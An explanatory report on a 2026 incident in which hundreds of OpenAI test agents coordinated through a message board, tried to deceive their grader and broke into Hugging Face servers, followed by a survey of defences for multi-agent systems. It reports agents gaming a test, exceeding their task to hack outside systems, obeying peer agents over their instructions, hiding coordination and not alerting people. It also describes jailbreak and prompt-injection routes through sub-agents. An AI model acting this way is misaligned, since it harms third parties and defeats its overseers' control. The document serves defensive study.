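In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had jailbroken the agents, and no attacker had planted instructions for them. The incident is still relevant to jailbreaking because a few agents began misbehaving where hundreds of others could see them. If agents readily follow their peers into an attack, someone who jailbreaks one agent might get help from many others without compromising them.

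OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

### A message board for stuck agents

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments and meant each to work alone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible.

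Starting in May, agents in OpenAI's training runs left each other messages in an internal service for installing software. An early message asked for a file that was missing from the agent's task. OpenAI erased the messages in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage. The company says the leaders handling the outage did not realise the message board existed.

On 8 July, after testing resumed, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same service, so it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board.

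The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the automated grader would check how they had obtained a flag. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, by METR's estimate about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator, although OpenAI had given it no authority over them.

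### From cheating to an attack

The board's founder had also suggested looking for useful material on Hugging Face. On 10 July, another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it.

Participation in the attack then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. The second figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly.

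That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and began assigning other agents to parts of the attack. Within 13 hours, the agents had gone from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. By then the attack had lost all 11 agents that METR identified as its main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

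On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found stolen key material and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software service, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Agents can therefore continue an attack that others began, even if the two groups never run at the same time.

### Why so many joined

METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

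| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents thought the attack might help them deceive the grader, while only a minority mentioned an assignment or a wish to help. More agents seem to have joined because of a useful discovery than because of orders. The coordinator that had sent many assignments did not lead the Hugging Face attack, and it lost interest when the attack seemed unlikely to help.

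Seeing other agents continue weakened agents' objections. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face, because its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no right to authorise it.

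Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another, which had a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run for an experiment but agreed after other agents told it to go ahead.

The agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one asked the board whether it should use a compromised system to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Some agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But none alerted a person, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so.

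METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its findings about motives. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Researchers did not check the table's classifications in detail.

### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI was measuring its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An attack like this is therefore much less likely to start in an ordinary product. This result doesn't show whether an agent with those safeguards would join an attack that other agents had already started.

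The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests either. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had missed earlier chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not have to stop.

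About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, and these copies were taking the same test, so a trick that helped one could help hundreds. Agents that do different jobs for a company would have less reason to join each other's projects.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks those that did were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them easier to influence. OpenAI's figures support this view, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

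This selection helps explain why the agents on the board cheated, but not why participation in the attack rose so quickly on 11 July. Many of the agents that joined had already been on the board for hours. They might have joined because their peers had, or because someone had posted a working method that they might have used even on their own. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents the same method with and without encouragement from peers. That would be difficult with the original research model, which OpenAI has withdrawn even from its own researchers.

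### Training agents to work together

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised ways to communicate, and the training reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the models were generalising from tasks where collaboration had helped.

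According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training models to serve as sub-agents is an important reason they defer to other agents. This would fit the "GO" exchange, since a model that has learned to carry out an orchestrator's requests may treat a message from an unknown peer the same way.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The rise during training was in communication, and an agent can communicate with others without obeying them. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison with a model that lacked sub-agent training. The research model had also learned to persist at impossible tasks and to exploit weaknesses in its training environments, and both could have led it towards the attack without deferring to other agents.

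OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson warns that training agents to resist one another can cause other problems. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to the training, and it disappeared when the company removed that training and some business-specific training from Claude Opus 4.8.

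### Coordination in other tests

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a smaller case that mostly involved another developer's model. AISI was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges (quoted in Willison, 2026). The actions failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and one running GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple.

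Anderson says Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Its instances also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and they used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Such an account can help a later agent even if the agent that created it has stopped running and never sent a message.

This makes it less likely that unsanctioned coordination is limited to OpenAI's research model. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to act as sub-agents too, but this is unconfirmed. If it doesn't, sub-agent training would be a less convincing explanation for the coordination at OpenAI.

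OpenAI's agents have also cooperated on less dangerous work. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* cites an investigation published on Collusion.wiki, which found that internal OpenAI agents had used several outside websites to share answers. Their tasks involved fetching information from the web, so agents also shared answers outside hacking tests. But copying a peer's answer is a much smaller step than joining its attack, so this case is weak evidence that agents would join an attack.

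### Safe agents and unsafe groups

Anderson argues that safety often fails to "compose", meaning that a group can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. Some properties do compose. For example, if none of ten agents has access to a password, neither does the group. Refusals may not compose, because an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

Hammond and colleagues similarly warned in 2025, before these incidents, that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't accept it. This is a problem for developers because they mostly test models one agent at a time.

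The GTG-1002 espionage campaign fits the argument well, but people designed that system to hide its purpose from the sub-agents, so it does not show that a group of agents would become dangerous on its own.

Many of the Hugging Face agents were already misbehaving alone, so they are a poor example of safe individuals forming an unsafe group. The agent that founded the board had been probing OpenAI's software service for ways to cheat for hours before it posted its first message. Individual agents also found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

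The incident is better evidence that a group can have abilities its members lack. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the grader handles that answer. Some agents left programs running that posted information about the grader to the board after the agents had stopped. This gave the other agents information they could not have gained from their own submissions. METR judges that the agents using the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a long time.

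The "GO" exchange comes closest to showing that a group can make an agent's behaviour worse, because the agent had paused on its own. But one exchange doesn't show how often this happens.

### What a jailbroken agent would change

The July agents were trying to pass a test, and some stopped pursuing an approach when it did not seem to help. A jailbroken agent could bring in a goal from outside, such as stealing customer records. Its operator could correct it, restart it and give it a larger budget, so it would be less likely to drift from the task.

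A jailbroken agent could also have posted a false "GO" on OpenAI's message board. Any agent could write under any name, and one triggered an unwanted action by accidentally impersonating another. At least 19 agents later posted keys for signing their messages, but a signature showed only that the sender held a particular key. A jailbroken agent could create its own key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

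A jailbroken agent would find it harder to get help from other agents if they had nothing to gain. Nearly all the agents in METR's sample expected the attack to help with their test, so a jailbroken agent would have had to present its own goal as useful to them. That might have been easy on this board, where many agents joined projects without thinking much about whether they would benefit. It would probably be harder among agents that book travel or write reports, especially with normal safeguards in place.

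But an attacker would not need every agent to join knowingly. On OpenAI's board, agents routinely gave away credentials, working exploits and technical advice. A jailbroken agent could have asked for any of these without saying why, and the agents that answered would have thought they were helping with the test.

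## Limits that contain a compromised agent

Developers and companies can limit a compromised agent by controlling whether it can start other agents, what those agents inherit, what they may do, what they accept from one another, and how long they run. Most of these limits are ordinary software checks, so they can work even if no model detects the attack.

### Why a check outside the model holds

A jailbreak changes the text a model produces but leaves the framework's code intact. If the framework checks every requested tool against a fixed list, it still rejects requests for any other tool after a jailbreak, because the check never processes the jailbreak.

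An instruction such as "never use the command line" protects less well than a limit enforced in software, because the model processes the instruction alongside everything else in its context, including the jailbreak. Jing and colleagues find that many recent designs enforce boundaries in software for this reason.

The check works only if every action passes through it, the list is correct, and the attacker cannot edit the list. Someone who has jailbroken an agent on their own laptop can often change its settings too, so these limits are most useful against prompt injection, and in products and workplaces where users don't control the framework.

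### Caps on starting agents

A cap on sub-agents that applies to each parent separately may allow far more of them than it seems to. With OpenClaw's defaults of five active children per agent and five layers, there could be 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once. OpenClaw also limits how many children can run at the same time, to eight by default, but its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that this limit too applies to each parent, so a sub-agent's children do not count toward the main agent's limit.

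Reducing the depth to two layers would cut the maximum from 3,905 to 30. Keeping five layers but allowing each agent only two children would cut it to 62. Claude Code's default limit of 20 covers the whole session, so extra layers don't raise it.

Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms also cap the rate of requests to models and the total resources that agents use. An attacker can get round a limit on simultaneous agents by starting a new batch whenever the last one finishes, but can't get round a cap on total resources this way. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that sets quotas and deadlines for each branch of the tree, and software on each machine ends any task that exceeds them.

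Agents launched from the command line can escape caps on spawning, so a company that wants to limit spawning has to restrict the command line as well.

### A jailbroken orchestrator asks for a shell

Cai and colleagues propose several fixes for the weaknesses they found in OpenClaw. Suppose the coffee assistant runs on a university server with these fixes. Its role allows it to search databases, read papers and write notes. The student has jailbroken it, and it now tries to start a sub-agent with shell access, which would let the sub-agent run commands on the server.

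1. **Spawning.** A central registry lists what each agent may do. The assistant may start sub-agents, so the registry permits this part of the request.
2. **Permissions.** The sub-agent's tools depend on its role, and a parent cannot grant a tool that it lacks. The assistant has no shell, so it cannot give one to a sub-agent.
3. **Memory.** The framework divides the assistant's memory into segments with labels such as "public", "task-local" and "privileged". It copies only the segments that the sub-agent's role may see. A sub-agent that looks for surveys might receive the list of databases but not the jailbreak.
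4. **Action.** The assistant can still write a brief that tells the sub-agent to run a command. If the sub-agent tries, the framework intercepts the call, finds no shell in the sub-agent's registry entry, and blocks it. Nobody can expand the entry after the sub-agent starts, so further prompting does not help.
5. **Clean-up.** If the assistant's memory contains a malicious instruction that it later withdraws, the framework records the withdrawal in a log that agents can add to but not edit. Before using inherited text, a sub-agent checks whether the log has revoked it.

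In the model, the registry stores the tool set φ(*b*) = τ(ρ(*b*)) for each sub-agent *b* and permits *b* to call tool *t* only if *t* ∈ φ(*b*). A parent *a* can grant *b* only tools that *a* itself has, so φ(*b*) ⊆ φ(*a*). An item that *b* inherits is valid only if the log contains no revocation of the item's segment after *b* was spawned.

Before a sub-agent can shut down a sibling, the registry also requires their shared parent to approve. If one sub-agent were checking for attacks, this rule would keep a compromised sibling from shutting it down without approval. It would not protect the checker from a jailbroken parent, which could approve the request or shut the checker down directly.

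The result would be different for a coding assistant, which usually has a shell. It could pass the shell to any sub-agent whose role allowed one, and the design specifies nothing that would stop a jailbroken parent from choosing such a role.

The memory filter depends on accurate labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. If the framework labels text from a malicious web page as public, the filter lets it through. The log is more useful after a prompt injection than after a jailbreak, because the parent controls it and a jailbroken parent is unlikely to revoke the instructions it is following.

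Cai and colleagues explain how each fix would have stopped their attacks, but they do not report testing a working version.

### When the reviewer fails

Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested a similar check in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026). Their system had a Supervisor that routed each task, a Researcher that gathered information, a Validator that reviewed the proposed action, and an Executor that carried it out on a database of email records. The Researcher and Validator ran a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

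Before acting, the Executor could check for a signed, single-use token showing that the Validator had approved that particular task. It could also check the action against a separate policy, regardless of the Validator's decision.

The first attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and had the key to sign them. In the second, the Researcher retrieved a document falsely claiming that the task already had approval. The table gives averages over three runs of the task set.

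| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| Document with a false approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Document with a false approval | On | 0% | 49.1% |

In the first attack, the Validator approved every unsafe task with or without the checks, but the checks prevented all of them from being carried out. When the researchers tested each check separately, the policy stopped every unsafe action. The token stopped none, because the attacker could sign it, and a signature only shows who approved an action, not whether the policy allows it.

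The researchers first had the policy use the same labels they used to grade the tasks, so it could hardly have failed. They therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, and again no unsafe task got through. But they wrote both the tasks and the list, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company would find it harder to write a list that fits its real work so well.

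The second attack never got the Validator to approve an unsafe task, but its false approvals led the Validator to block 49.1% of safe tasks. The researchers added another agent to remove false approvals before the Validator read them, which cut that share to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of unsafe tasks, but the Executor's checks stopped them. The false approvals were easy to spot, so a subtler attack might get past both agents.

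A policy of this kind checks the action and the resources involved, but not the purpose. An agent with permission to send email could still send the wrong file to the wrong person. The policy could also allow a harmful task that an orchestrator had split into permitted steps.

Narrower permissions reduce this problem. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing an agent's authority at every handoff and checking that authority again before each privileged action. For example, the library's purchasing agent might have permission to buy one specific book for the student instead of general permission to spend.

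A company can also keep passwords away from agents altogether. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and performs the operation itself. A compromised agent can still misuse its permissions through the intermediary, but it has no password to steal or pass to its sub-agents.

### What agents accept from one another

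Developers can also try to make the models more suspicious of other agents' messages. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, each with a role such as manager, data analyst or robot technician. After the agents began a legitimate project, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion.

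The instruction often passed through several agents before it reached the robot. In one run, the chemistry adviser told the modelling agent that an urgent job for a client took priority over everything else. The modelling agent passed this to the manager, who told the robot technician to prepare, and the technician ran the code. Agents usually reworded the instruction instead of copying it. In *Mind Viruses*, paraphrasing gradually changed a message until it was harmless, but here the instruction only had to keep its meaning for a few steps.

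The researchers compared safety instructions, which told agents to watch for malicious messages, with "vaccines", which were false memories of receiving and refusing a malicious request. The active version of each defence also encouraged agents to warn the others.

To measure the loss of cooperation, the researchers separately gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

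| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions reduced explosions but made agents much less cooperative. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The active vaccine gave the best average protection without measurably reducing cooperation.

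The defences' effects varied between models. Instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe, and GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive vaccine. These models are now old, and the explosion rate for each combination of model and defence comes from only 36 runs. Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since a good colleague should question some of them.

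Even with the best defence, one run in ten ended in an explosion. The researchers used only simple attacks, and someone who knew about the vaccine could design a message to get round it. These defences are therefore better used alongside outside checks than in place of them.

Companies can also control the format of messages between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend structured forms instead of free text. A purchase request with fields for a title, a price and an account number has little room for a hidden instruction, although a "notes" field would add some.

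They also recommend recording where shared files come from. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have helped expose the mistake.

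### Stopping a whole tree

An operator who wants to stop a compromised agent has to find every agent it started. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for each running agent, linked to a named person, and a log of every handoff. Without separate identities, two sub-agents that run the same model under a shared account may look identical in the records.

They also recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that sub-agents have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. A jailbroken orchestrator might not pass the signal on, so it is safer for the framework to send it.

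Someone also needs the authority to use these controls and enough time to notice that something is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many decisions each reviewer handles and pausing low-priority agents when the review queue gets too long. Companies can test reviewers by slipping known bad outputs into the queue.

#### Actions that continue after a stop

Pressing "stop" or "reject" does not always prevent an agent's action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but all five paused only one branch of the work. If an agent requested two actions at once, the second could go ahead while the person was still deciding on the first. Some actions also went ahead after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

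In tests with live models, an action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model requested the risky combination of actions. The flaw did not appear in more natural customer-service tasks, where models made changes one at a time. However, an attacker could use a prompt injection to produce the combination.

Khan's solution is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. Like the other outside checks, it works only if agents cannot bypass it.

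#### Revoking authority

Work that an agent has already handed off can also survive the agent's shutdown. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that fits the university example. Suppose the assistant has sent an order to the library's purchasing agent. The university then cancels the assistant's task, revokes its password and confirms that its program has ended. The order is still in the purchasing agent's queue, so the library may still pay for it. Shutting down the purchasing agent would stop that order, but also everyone else's orders.

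Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority behind the assistant's work and having every service reject actions that depend on it. The purchasing agent can continue to serve people who have their own valid authority. Their system reports the work as stopped, not stopped or unknown, and never takes a missing response to mean that the work has stopped. In a small set of tests, a scheduled action still went ahead after cancellation alone. It also went ahead after the authority was withdrawn centrally, unless the service that would carry out the action also blocked it.

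Credentials that expire quickly make it less important to find every sub-agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which sub-agents keep their access only while the parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the operator stops the parent, its descendants lose access after a predictable delay. But if nobody has noticed that the parent is jailbroken, it can keep renewing their access.

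Revocation also takes time to spread. In a simulation of ten agents with three levels of delegation, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) found that even the fastest method let about 15 operations through before the revocation reached every agent.

#### Agents outside the tree

An agent may have acted on a compromised agent's output without being its descendant. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock for this case. It records which agent read what, traces bad information forward from its source, and blocks only the agents or actions that information has reached.

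In a smart home test, a planner had given an assistant a faulty schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users. When nothing was done about the alert, 13 more faulty commands reached a lamp. Blocking the schedule at its source made no difference, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped an unrelated agent that controlled other devices.

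Airlock blocked all 13 faulty commands and let the unrelated agent send all 10 of its commands. Stopping the assistant's whole team had the same effect on these commands, but it also stopped the assistant from answering users. One version of Airlock let the assistant keep answering, although most of its answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

Airlock raises an alarm when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but it relies on other detectors to identify faulty content. It isn't designed for agents that try to evade it, and it can't remove whatever led the agents to misbehave. Zhan and colleagues point out that halting OpenAI's test runs and wiping the agents' message board in July 2026 did not end that incident, because new agents built another board within two days.

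### What a provider can see and ban

The provider of a hosted model can compare sessions on the same account and may recognise an attack that is split among sub-agents, even if each task looks harmless on its own. It can then ban the account, which is how providers have ended several real campaigns.

Spreading the work over many accounts or providers makes this harder, and if the agents run on a hijacked model, the attacker can move to another server after a ban.

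The AI Village eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but Reid and colleagues note that such a ban has no effect on other platforms. They advise companies to work out which agents they can control directly and which depend on contracts or shared rules. This can be hard to know because a customer who seems to be a person may be using an agent.

### Attackers who run their own models

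None of these limits can stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model in a private framework. The attacker can remove the caps and the model's refusals, give every sub-agent a shell and delete the logs, and no provider can step in. The number of agents then depends mainly on how much hardware the attacker can buy, rent or hijack.

The remaining defences are on the victim's side. A company can patch its software, limit login attempts and restrict what its own agents may do. If the library's purchasing agent checks every order against a separate policy, it will reject any order that breaks the policy, whether the request comes from a student's jailbroken assistant or from a model running on a stranger's computer.
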